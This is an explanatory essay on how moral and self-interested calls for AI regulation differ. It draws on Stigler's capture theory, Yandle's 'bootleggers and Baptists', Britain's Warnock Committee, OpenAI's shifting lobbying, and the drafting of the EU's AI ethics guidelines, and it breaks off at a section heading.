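# Ethics-driven and industry-driven calls for AI regulation

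## What separates a moral call for regulation from a self-interested one

Churches, national ethics councils, campaign groups and researchers have asked governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and so have the companies that build it. Some want a treaty against weapons that select their own targets. Some want *licensing*, a requirement to get government approval before building or releasing an AI system, or *preemption*, a national law or order that stops states or provinces from making or enforcing their own rules. In the United States, state legislators introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills within a year, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets.

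An *ethics-driven call* is a demand for AI rules from people or groups who give moral reasons (dignity, harm, justice) and have no large commercial stake in the rules. It often comes from an *ethics body*, a religious or secular organisation whose job is to give moral advice. An *industry-driven call* is a demand for or against AI rules from firms that would have to follow the rules or would profit from them.

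Firms also give moral reasons for regulation, which makes the two kinds of call hard to tell apart. Suppose an executive tells a legislature that powerful AI models could help someone build a biological weapon, and asks for licensing. Her argument is moral, but her firm has a stake in the rule. Her request raises four separate issues. The first is her motive, which might be fear of the weapon, hope of shutting out rivals, or both. The second is whether her argument is sound, which doesn't depend on her motive. The third is the content of the rule, including who needs a licence, what tests a model must pass, and who decides. The fourth is the rule's effect on weapons, prices and competitors once it is in force.

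Public debate often confuses the motive for a proposed rule, the argument for it, and the rule itself. Critics who say "they only want to crush their rivals" are making a claim about motive, which doesn't establish that the rule would harm those rivals. When a supporter answers "but the danger is real," that defends the argument for regulation but doesn't address the text of the bill.

### Stigler and regulatory capture

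The suspicion that firms seek regulation to profit from it is best known from *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971). The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under, and that its design and operation mainly serve them. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. This process is usually called *regulatory capture*, meaning that regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase.

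Stigler asked why an industry with political power seeks rules when it could seek money. He answered that subsidies attract new competitors. A cash subsidy to oil refiners would have drawn in new refiners to share it, while quotas on imported oil protected the existing firms. The quotas cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, but $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry if it could have kept new firms out. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not let in one new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

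Stigler also ran a statistical test on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Limits were looser where farms owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where roads were good. Together, the three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheelers. Texas and Louisiana favored the railways more openly, capping the load at 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more railway stations and at 14,000 pounds for one that served a single station and so took no business from the railway. But road quality is a public concern, since heavy trucks break up bad roads, so private interests did not explain everything even in Stigler's own test.

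In a sceptical essay for ProMarket's collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that industry does not generally acquire regulation. He thinks it nearly always matters a great deal whether regulators believe a rule will do good. We then need to explain where those beliefs come from and whose information regulators find credible. This is hardly reassuring for AI, because the companies hold most of the information.

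### Bootleggers and Baptists

Capture alone does not explain why voters and politicians go along. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) adds the missing explanation. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, had spent part of the 1970s reviewing proposed federal rules. He expected companies to fight the costly ones, but some companies were afraid he would get rid of them.

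The economist Bruce Yandle used laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays to explain how moral and self-interested groups can support the same regulation. Baptists campaign for such a law on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it shuts down their legal competitors for a day. "Bootleggers and Baptists" has since become the name for any coalition in which one side wants a rule on moral grounds and the other profits from it. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the term to AI in 2023.

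Sixteen years later, Yandle added two refinements in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. He argued that getting a regulation adopted takes both moral appeals and campaign money, and that whether a business profits usually depends on the rule's details. A bootlegger wants a ban on Sunday sales, but a ban on Sunday drinking, which a Baptist might like even better, would ruin him. Yandle's main example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly equipment for cleaning the exhaust, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because western coal had lost the advantage of being cleaner. Yandle sees some provisions as signs of such a coalition: requiring a particular technology instead of setting a target, holding new plants to stricter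 standards than old ones, and exempting existing businesses.

Campaigners and companies that support the same regulation need not be conspiring, or even cynical. People in an industry may share the campaigners' worries about it, as the R Street Institute notes. Or the two sides may want the same thing for different reasons, and the campaigners need not want the companies to profit. In the early 1990s, court rulings and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had itself restricted logging on 320,000 acres, and it employed biologists to look for owls, though not on its own timberland. Lumber prices soared, and in the first quarter of 1992 the company earned $86.6 million, 81% more than a year earlier.

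The R Street Institute goes too far in concluding that such a coalition produces the same result as direct industry lobbying for favourable laws. The logging restrictions enriched Weyerhaeuser, but they also kept the owls' forest standing. Whether saving the forest was worth enriching the company is a question about the rule, not its supporters' motives. Yandle's theory explains how a rule wins enough support to pass and to last, but it does not show that the Baptists were wrong. The institute itself would rather leave AI to insurers and voluntary standard-setting bodies than to public regulators. An accusation of capture is useful to anyone who opposes all regulation, including the firms that would be regulated.

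A company can also use ethical language or advisers to look responsible while avoiding binding rules, a practice called *ethics washing*. It might publish a set of principles, appoint a board of philosophers with no power over its products, and then tell legislators that a law is unnecessary. This differs from regulatory capture, in which a rule exists but suits the industry, because the company hopes to avoid any rule at all.

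### What a compliance cost does to competition

The most common criticism of AI firms that ask for regulation is that the rules would hurt their smaller rivals more than the firms themselves. That can happen, but it doesn't always. Suppose a law requires safety tests that cost $10 million per model, whatever the size of the developer, and two firms each release one model a year.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
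|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Cost of the tests | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 50% |
| Cost if firms with revenue under $100 million are exempt | $10 million | nothing |

If both firms have a 20% profit margin before the law takes effect, the law cuts the large firm's profit from $2 billion to $1.99 billion, which its shareholders may not notice. It turns the small firm's $4 million profit into a $6 million loss, and the firm closes or sells itself.

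The large firm does not necessarily gain. To earn back $10 million at a 20% margin, it needs $50 million of new sales, and the failed rival's entire revenue was $20 million. The law pays for itself only if it removes three such rivals and all their customers move to the large firm, or if it stops one rival that would have grown big. A large firm that backs the law may therefore be trying to protect itself from a competitor that hardly exists yet, or it may be willing to lose a little money for the sake of safety, and these figures are consistent with either motive.

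Some existing rules burden small firms more than large ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two cases from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can afford it far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, meant to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business. Both rules could still be good on balance, since a rule can protect health or savings while also weakening competition. Dickinson (2026) goes further in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that rules written for one technology entrench incumbents because the benefits of a bad rule go to a few organised firms while everyone else bears a small share of the burden. He concludes that legislators dealing with AI should mostly rely on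 general law, such as liability for harm.

With the exemption in the table's last row, however, the small firm pays nothing and the large one still pays $10 million, so the small firm gains the advantage. Legislatures do write rules that favour small firms. Stigler found that oil import quotas gave small refiners 11.4% of their daily input, against 3.8% for the largest. He thought this pattern was typical of industries with many firms, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

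An exemption can also harm firms near its threshold. A firm with revenue just under $100 million makes about $20 million in profit. If it crosses the threshold, it owes $10 million for the tests, and at the same margin it needs $150 million in revenue to make as much profit as before. The largest firm may be content with a law that discourages medium-sized companies from growing. Whether an AI rule favours incumbents therefore depends on its thresholds and the cost of compliance, and anyone can read the thresholds in the bill.

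### Does motive matter?

If the effects of a rule depend on its text, one might judge the rule without asking about its supporters' motives. Suppose a brake manufacturer lobbies for a law that requires better brakes on every car. The cars will stop in the same distance whether the manufacturer cares about pedestrians or only about sales. Logicians call accepting or rejecting a claim because of its source the *genetic fallacy*. Examples include "the AI companies want this rule, so it must be bad" and "the bishops want this rule, so it must be good".

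That reasoning is correct for arguments, but much of what legislators hear is testimony. When a company reports that an unreleased model can do something dangerous, or that a proposed test would take two years, outsiders often have only its word to go on. The R Street Institute makes the same observation about AI generally, saying that lawmakers have to rely on industry expertise when they write the rules because the systems are complex. With testimony, it is reasonable to ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false.

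Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain danger is real, and suppose an expert would certainly report it if it were. If the expert has nothing to gain and would raise a false alarm only one time in ten, the report should raise the legislator's estimate to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%. If the expert's firm profits from the alarm and the expert would raise it whether or not the danger is real, the estimate should stay at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1), or 20%. People who dismiss such reports as "capture" tend to miss that the report is no reason to lower the estimate either.

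A speaker's motive is evidence about a claim only when the claim is factual, outsiders cannot check it at a reasonable cost, and the speaker would gain from being believed even if it were false. Once an independent laboratory can test the claim, readers can rely on the result instead of the speaker's word, and the motive no longer matters. Motive also has no bearing on whether a moral principle is sound or what a published bill requires. A statement deserves more trust if it costs the speaker money than if it is profitable. Self-interest is equally a reason to doubt a firm that calls its models harmless and asks not to be regulated. There is less commercial reason to doubt ethics bodies, though a campaign group that raises funds by warning of a danger has some reason to keep finding it dangerous.

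What a speaker privately wants is in any case hard to establish. What the speaker stands to gain is easier, and it does most of the same work. Four questions follow, which can be put to any call for regulation:

1. What did the callers ask for, and on what grounds?
2. Who gains from it?
3. What changed, and was the change binding?
4. What shows that the moral argument caused the change?

A *binding rule* carries legal penalties, whereas a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment. The fourth question is the hardest because a law that follows a moral appeal may have come from the appeal, from an industry that wanted the same law, or from a scandal in between. Good evidence that the appeal led to the law would be a statute containing the ethics body's distinctive proposal, or legislators acting against the interests that usually influence them.

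### A benchmark: the Warnock Committee

Britain's law on embryo research is a useful test of the questions because it is old enough for its results to be known, and a moral inquiry took place early in its development. When Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978, Britain had no law on the human embryos that the new technique created in the laboratory. The government set up an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock in July 1982 and published its report on 18 July 1984, according to Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament.

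Warnock (1985) writes in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* that the committee wanted every research project on human embryos to require a licence. It wanted the licensing body to include lay people with no financial interest in the research, and it wanted inspectors to check on the laboratories. It also wanted anyone who kept an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation to face criminal prosecution.

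Warnock openly acknowledges that the grounds were mixed. The case for allowing research was partly utilitarian, because research had brought great benefits and would bring more. The 14-day limit, she writes, was "not utilitarian at all, but intuitive", and perhaps sentimental. Weighing only pleasure and pain would have justified keeping embryos under anaesthetic for weeks, which no one would tolerate. The committee also refused to argue about when life begins. Everyone agrees that an embryo is alive, as are egg and sperm, but what one may do to it is a question of value that biological facts can't settle.

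The committee also did not think that showing a practice to be wrong was enough to justify a law against it. Most members thought surrogacy was wrong, but they did not want to criminalise it in itself, because such a law would be intrusive and impossible to enforce. They wanted the criminal law to apply only to commercial agencies. An ethics-driven call for regulation has to show both that a practice is wrong and that a law against it is justified, and many such calls show only that the practice is wrong.

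Warnock argues that law has to be definite even when a society's moral opinion is divided and confused, and that it has to apply to people who reject its moral basis. Around day 14 the primitive streak appears, the first trace of the future body's axis, and after that an embryo can no longer split into twins. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, reports that the developmental biologist Anne McLaren, a member of the committee, proposed day 14 after the committee had also looked at days 5 and 11. The abstract of *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* dates the choice to a meeting on 9 November 1983. Warnock wanted the law to name a number of days because a stage of development would have left room for dispute. "Everybody can count up to 14," she said in BioNews' *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule*.

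Critics on both sides called the 14-day limit arbitrary. Cavaliere reports that no one could show a moral difference between an embryo of 13 days and one of 15. Opponents of research concluded that Parliament should ban it all, while supporters concluded that scientists should carry on for as long as they technically could. Both sides judged the limit as moral philosophy, but it was a compromise that people with incompatible views could live under, so it did not need to be the uniquely correct number. Three members of the committee rejected even this compromise and refused to endorse embryo research.

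The answer to the second question is awkward, because the scientists gained. Warnock says that they wanted legislation so that they could work without the threat of private prosecutions or disruption by protesters, and that many were glad to hand over part of the moral burden. The 14-day limit did not restrict their research at the time, since, as Cavaliere notes, researchers could keep embryos alive for only about seven days until 2016. But Yandle's scheme only partly fits this case. The regulated profession did want the rule, but the most fervent moral campaigners, such as the anti-abortion group LIFE, lobbied against it because they wanted a ban.

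There is no doubt about the third question. Embryo research was lawful in Britain before the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as a speaker reminded the Commons in a debate that year (Hansard). The Act required a licence for it and made it a crime to keep an embryo beyond 14 days. More than a dozen countries have the same limit in law.

The evidence that the moral argument caused this is mixed. The Act contains the committee's 14-day limit, and members of Parliament reached it on a free vote, without party instructions. On 23 April 1990 they rejected an amendment that would have banned embryo research by 366 votes to 195, according to *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, a page by The Christian Institute, a campaign group. Warnock told BioNews that the 14-day cut-off was the only reason the proposal got through Parliament, but she was judging her own work more than thirty years later,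 so her claim calls for the same caution as any author's. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* traces the limit to a US government ethics board in 1979, before her committee adopted it. Warnock also said that almost everyone wanted some law, so one might have passed anyway.

It seems most likely that Britain would have regulated embryo research anyway and that the committee determined how. Licensing suited the scientists. The criminal limit at a fixed day was a concession to people who thought the embryo mattered morally, and it is the part of the Act that is not well explained by commercial or professional interest.

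The committee's authority rested on time, evidence and the lack of a visible stake, rather than on expertise in ethics. The philosophers Peter Singer and Deane Wells had proposed that such committees should consist of ethical experts, but Warnock replied that there are none, in the sense of people whose verdict others should accept without question. By Cavaliere's count, her committee had evidence from around 300 organisations and individuals in the field, and 695 submissions from the public. Warnock thought the lack of a visible stake mattered a good deal. She told BioNews that opponents of embryo research would not have trusted a report from a committee led by a doctor or a scientist, because they believed that such people had no regard for morality.

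The 14-day limit began to constrain researchers in 2016, when two teams kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. Scientists and some ethicists immediately called for an extension. Warnock opposed it. She argued in a talk, reported in BioNews' *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*, that the public needed more time, as it had needed the six years between her report and the Act. In 2024 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the regulator her committee had proposed, recommended a limit of 28 days, BioNews reported.

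## OpenAI's 2023 request to be licensed, and what it lobbied for afterwards

British embryologists had welcomed a licensing body because it let them work undisturbed. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to license companies like his own. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT the previous November. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman suggested in his opening statement that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for AI models above some threshold of capability.

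The senators wanted more than that. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and agreed that an agency should be able to take the licence away. When another Republican, John Kennedy, asked each witness for specific reforms in plain English, Altman gave three:

1. A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could revoke the licence.
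2. A model would have to pass set tests before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
3. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

Altman did not want everyone to need a licence. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the law should not slow down small companies, researchers or open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. The easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used to train a model, but he preferred one based on what the model can do. Asked for examples, he suggested the ability to change a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. Yet he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for much more powerful future systems, and not for "what these models are capable of today". The two answers are hard to reconcile, because it is hard to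 argue that the models of 2023 could not change anyone's beliefs. If he meant what he told Hirono, OpenAI would not have needed a licence for the models it had that year.

The other two witnesses' testimony makes it harder to explain Altman's request as what any big company would want. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a far older firm, asked for less regulation than Altman did. She opposed a new agency and wanted rules on particular uses of AI instead of on the technology. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry and an emeritus professor of psychology who had founded AI companies himself, asked for at least as much as Altman. He wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs and an agency that could recall products.

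Altman also told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance. That weakens one reason to doubt him, but OpenAI still needed customers and investors.

### Brussels in 2022, Washington in 2025

Five weeks after the hearing, TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI had been working to weaken the European Union's draft AI Act. The article drew on documents that TIME had obtained through freedom of information requests. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* summarises the documents. In 2022 the company repeatedly told European officials that the law should not treat its general-purpose systems as "high risk", a label that would have brought strict duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 included amendments that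 OpenAI had proposed.

OpenAI lobbied in Europe before Altman testified, so it already held both positions at the time and did not change its position afterwards. The two are, strictly speaking, compatible, because a company can ask for licences for powerful future systems and light rules for the ones it sells now.

The two positions imply different designs for a law, though. In Washington, Altman wanted the government to regulate the model and its developer. If a general-purpose model is not classified as high-risk, the duties fall mainly on whoever puts it to a risky use, such as an employer who sorts job applications with it. IBM recommended something close to this at the Senate hearing, where Montgomery praised the European approach of regulating uses.

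By 2025 OpenAI's message in Washington had changed too. In March it sent the White House proposals for a national AI Action Plan, asking for federal preemption of state AI laws and offering voluntary cooperation with the federal government. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May, the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked Altman about a system requiring government approval of AI products in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He also said that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of it going too far. Congress had not by then created the kind of agency he had described two years earlier.

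### The accusation that OpenAI wanted a moat

In June 2023, three weeks after Altman's first testimony, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the heads of AI companies were "bootleggers" who stood to profit if regulation created a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source software. JD Vance, the US vice president, made the same argument at an international summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the regulation would benefit the public or the incumbent.

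Yandle himself was more careful in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. He thought Altman's appeal might well be altruistic ("who can know?"), but he also saw a potential bootlegger in it, since the first company under a licensing system helps write the standards for everyone else. He also worried about "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products alongside regulators. Firms in a sandbox may learn what their rivals are developing, which gives them less reason to compete.

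OpenAI's conduct doesn't fit well with the idea that it wanted licensing as a moat. Altman asked the senators to exempt small companies, which a moat is supposed to keep out, and the cost of compliance would not have stopped many others. Safety tests at $10 million per model, the figure in the earlier example, would add only 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run. An economist at a US think tank similarly told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry doesn't apply to training on that scale. But a licensing agency could still keep competitors out by refusing them licenses, as the airline regulator did in Stigler's example.

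The strongest evidence against the moat theory is Altman's 2025 testimony, in which he argued against a moat. One would have been worth more to OpenAI then than in 2023, because the company had more serious competitors, including the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

A weaker form of the accusation is still plausible. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to do the same. Altman's 2023 proposals fit this description quite well. He told the senators that OpenAI already tested its systems extensively before release, brought in external experts and obtained independent audits, and that it had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, its newest model. He then recommended mandatory tests and independent audits.

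### Belief, politics and the habits of the industry

Altman may have meant what he said at the hearing. One policy analyst in the Wei study thought that some companies do want public safety to come first, and nothing in the hearing rules that out. But sincerity alone does not explain the change in position by 2025. Someone who believes that future systems will be dangerous enough to need a licence should want the licence more as those systems get closer, unless he has changed his mind about governments. Altman's remark about rules going too far suggests that he had, though he made it at a convenient time.

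American politics had shifted a good deal in those two years. In 2023, senators from both parties were talking about new agencies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by dropping safety oversight because it will then win the AI race. Abiri dates the belief's spread among policymakers to 2022, which seems too early for the Senate, but his description fits Washington in 2025 well. That June, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". But less than a year later, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the administration had assigned the renamed centre to review AI models. The newsletter likened the mood to a mild panic.

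OpenAI's public positions have followed these swings closely. Altman asked for a licence when senators were keen on one, opposed prior approval when the government was hostile to it, and supported a slowdown in AI development in 2026, when officials were alarmed again. Three examples don't prove much, and changes in the technology may also explain the shifts. But if a company's views on regulation move with the government's, its latest statement doesn't reliably indicate what it will support in two years.

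Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposes a central AI regulator, doubts the moat theory for a different reason. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades and have preferred to exploit existing rules. His example is Amazon, which the legal scholar Lina Khan described as planning its growth around the antitrust laws. One company is weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry, and Altman's 2023 testimony is an obvious possible exception.

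Ball is more persuasive on who else might capture an AI agency. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and these are among the most powerful interest groups in American politics. Any of them could lobby the agency to slow AI down, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review any model output in that profession's field. Ball's own remedy would also benefit developers, because it would let them opt in to oversight by private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

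The simplest account of OpenAI's record is that it supported regulation in general but asked for less whenever a government proposed a specific text. It did so with the European draft in 2022. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed basic documentation and review on the largest developers. Large parts of the industry fought it, as AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* recounts, and an OpenAI executive warned that it might slow progress. This behavior is consistent with a company that cared only about its costs and its reputation, but also with one that feared its future products and thought legislators were bad at drafting. The record doesn't show OpenAI working steadily to get itself licensed.

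### What seventeen policy experts feared

Andreessen and Vance assume that captured regulation is too strict, but most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in January and February 2024 worried that it would be too lax. The researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. They define regulatory capture more broadly than Stigler did, as any policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. This includes laws that lobbyists have weakened as well as laws that shut out competitors.

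The researchers showed each expert a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, which means deciding which problems and solutions officials think about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, companies tell officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or publish their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for any law. They also like to argue about engineering. The former congressional staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows far more of the relevant statistics and can always produce new ones.

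Advocacy, named in 13 interviews, is ordinary lobbying through private meetings, dinners and briefings. Wei and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Trade associations do some of the least visible lobbying. A congressional staffer said that they generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, which lets a member company sound more supportive of regulation in public than the association it funds. Wei and colleagues also say that many firms support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. One of their two sources for this is TIME's report on OpenAI, so their claim does not independently confirm that report.

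Academic capture, meaning influence over the researchers whom officials consult, came up in ten interviews. University laboratories depend on companies for money and for the computing power that large models need. A company can benefit without changing anyone's opinion by funding people who already agree with it. One AI ethics researcher described asking a group of strong critics of corporate influence at an academic conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and said that a large percentage had.

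Experts in nine interviews described information management, which is control over what outsiders can learn. They complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies would not describe their training data. Companies also pick out flattering examples of responsible use, which suggest that a law is unnecessary.

The experts feared weak rules more than strict ones, mostly because they saw companies asking for weak rules. They described firms seeking exemptions, pushing duties from a model's developers onto its users, and offering self-regulation as a substitute for law. In Europe, companies had tried to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source software and to raise the computing threshold for its stricter rules, so that fewer models would be covered. Some experts also expected poor enforcement. A funder of technology projects recalled that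 Facebook had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements, and said that such violations could go on for ten years because the enforcers didn't understand what was happening. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, and in one of those the expert thought AI companies had so far had too little commercial success to be building barriers to competition.

Wei and colleagues are suspicious of companies and investors who accuse others of regulatory capture when the accusation serves their own interests. One of their examples is Andreessen, whose firm invests in start-ups. Start-ups would benefit if licences were not required.

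Interviews like these can show how influence works, since a congressional staffer is well placed to say who visits the office, but not whether it succeeds. The count of 15 is the number of interviews in which agenda-setting came up as important, after the researchers had put it on a list, not the number of laws that changed as a result. The sample was small and not random, and it left out the people accused. Establishing capture would require knowing what the rule would have been without the lobbying and whether the public would have been better off under that rule. Most of the experts did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured.

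### Who brings evidence to regulators

Comments to US federal agencies are one channel of influence that leaves a complete written record. Anyone can submit a comment when an agency proposes a rule or asks for information, and an agency that makes a rule has to consider the comments it receives. OpenAI's March 2025 proposals were one such comment. Legal scholars have warned of "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that they gain control of the decision. If that were happening in AI, one would expect businesses to supply the most evidence.

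*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) found that they supply fewer citations than almost everyone else. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed duplicates and anything under two pages, which left 2,664 comments, and used a language model to extract the citations. The model found between 81% and 90% of the citations that human annotators did, depending on the format, and about a fifth of what it extracted was wrong. The table gives the researchers' estimates for comments of equal length. The last column applies each ratio to the four citations they estimate for a typical business comment.

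| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Expected citations in a typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The gap is widest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the rate of businesses. Companies mostly cited websites. Their trade associations cited more legal and government sources than the companies did, and the researchers suggest this may reflect a division of labour between the two.

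Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups do. About half of business comments did so, but the difference from other groups was not statistically reliable. Only 38 commenters, 5% of the total, made 55% of all self-citations, and they included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. Of the businesses' citations to their own research, 64% were to work that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

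These results count against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence through public comments. They don't rule out information management, because a firm that keeps its data to itself will also cite very little. They are also weak evidence about influence, since many of the 40 proposals have not led to any regulation, and a company with access to private meetings may not need to cite evidence in its public comments. The researchers mention a separate study, of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

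The title's "honest brokers" are experts who widen a decision-maker's choices, while "issue advocates" argue for one choice. Tran and colleagues class civil society groups as honest brokers, because these groups cite many kinds of source, and businesses as issue advocates. This goes beyond their data. They acknowledge that the data do not record what any comment recommended, and a campaign group can cite many kinds of source in support of a single demand.

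### Safety research as a reason to wait

Companies can also affect the law through their safety work. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that technologies companies present as protective often help them avoid or shape regulation. To avoid regulation, a company can move an activity outside an existing law. For example, a company that trains a model on synthetic data, which is computer-generated to resemble real records, can argue that privacy law does not apply because the data describe no actual person.

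Shaping future law is subtler, and here Yew and Judge focus on evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous and promise to take certain precautions if those abilities reach a certain level, which makes voluntary commitments look sufficient. They also describe the science of testing as "nascent", OpenAI's word in a 2023 submission to the US government, which becomes a reason to fund more research and delay binding rules. The research makes the tests more respectable, which strengthens the case for voluntary commitments. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land so that an approaching fire has nothing left to burn.

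They do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere, and their argument doesn't depend on either claim. That is also a weakness, because almost any safety measure could make a law seem less urgent, so the theory would fit a company that was honestly trying to make its products safe as well as one that was stalling. The science of testing also really was young in 2023.

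In 2023, when OpenAI was calling safety tests nascent, Altman asked the Senate to make models pass them before release. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework described its investment in "science-backed" evaluations that would indicate with high precision when a system had crossed a dangerous threshold. That same year, Altman told the Senate that prior approval would be disastrous. If immature tests had been the objection to a binding rule, his support should have grown as the tests improved.

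## The European Union's ethics guidelines and the AI Act

The European Union issued ethics guidelines for AI before it passed a law, and critics suspected companies of using the guidelines to delay it. In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. It asked the group to write voluntary guidelines for people who build or use AI, and separate recommendations for governments. The guidelines came out on 8 April 2019. Five years later the EU adopted the AI Act, a binding law that carries heavy fines and refers to the group by name.

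The group had 52 members. According to slides that one of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, showed at the European Parliament (Metzinger (2019)), 23 came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, and only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* gives industry 26 seats, or half, by counting trade associations. The chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence, on the grounds that they contained personal data. The group had nine months, and many of its members worked for companies that a law would bind, whereas Britain's Warnock Committee drew its authority from two years of work and from having no visible stake in the result.

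The Commission wanted companies there because they would have to carry out the guidelines, explains Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group at the Commission. She says the aim was to get beyond abstract principles, which many organisations had already published. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the result, seven requirements for any AI system:

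1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and a human can supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attacks, works accurately and has a fallback plan.
3. Privacy and data governance: its makers protect personal data and control the quality of the data they use.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and someone can trace and explain its decisions.
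5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: its makers consider future generations and other living beings.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress.

A checklist turned these into questions for developers. Nobody had to answer them.

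### How the red lines became "concerns"

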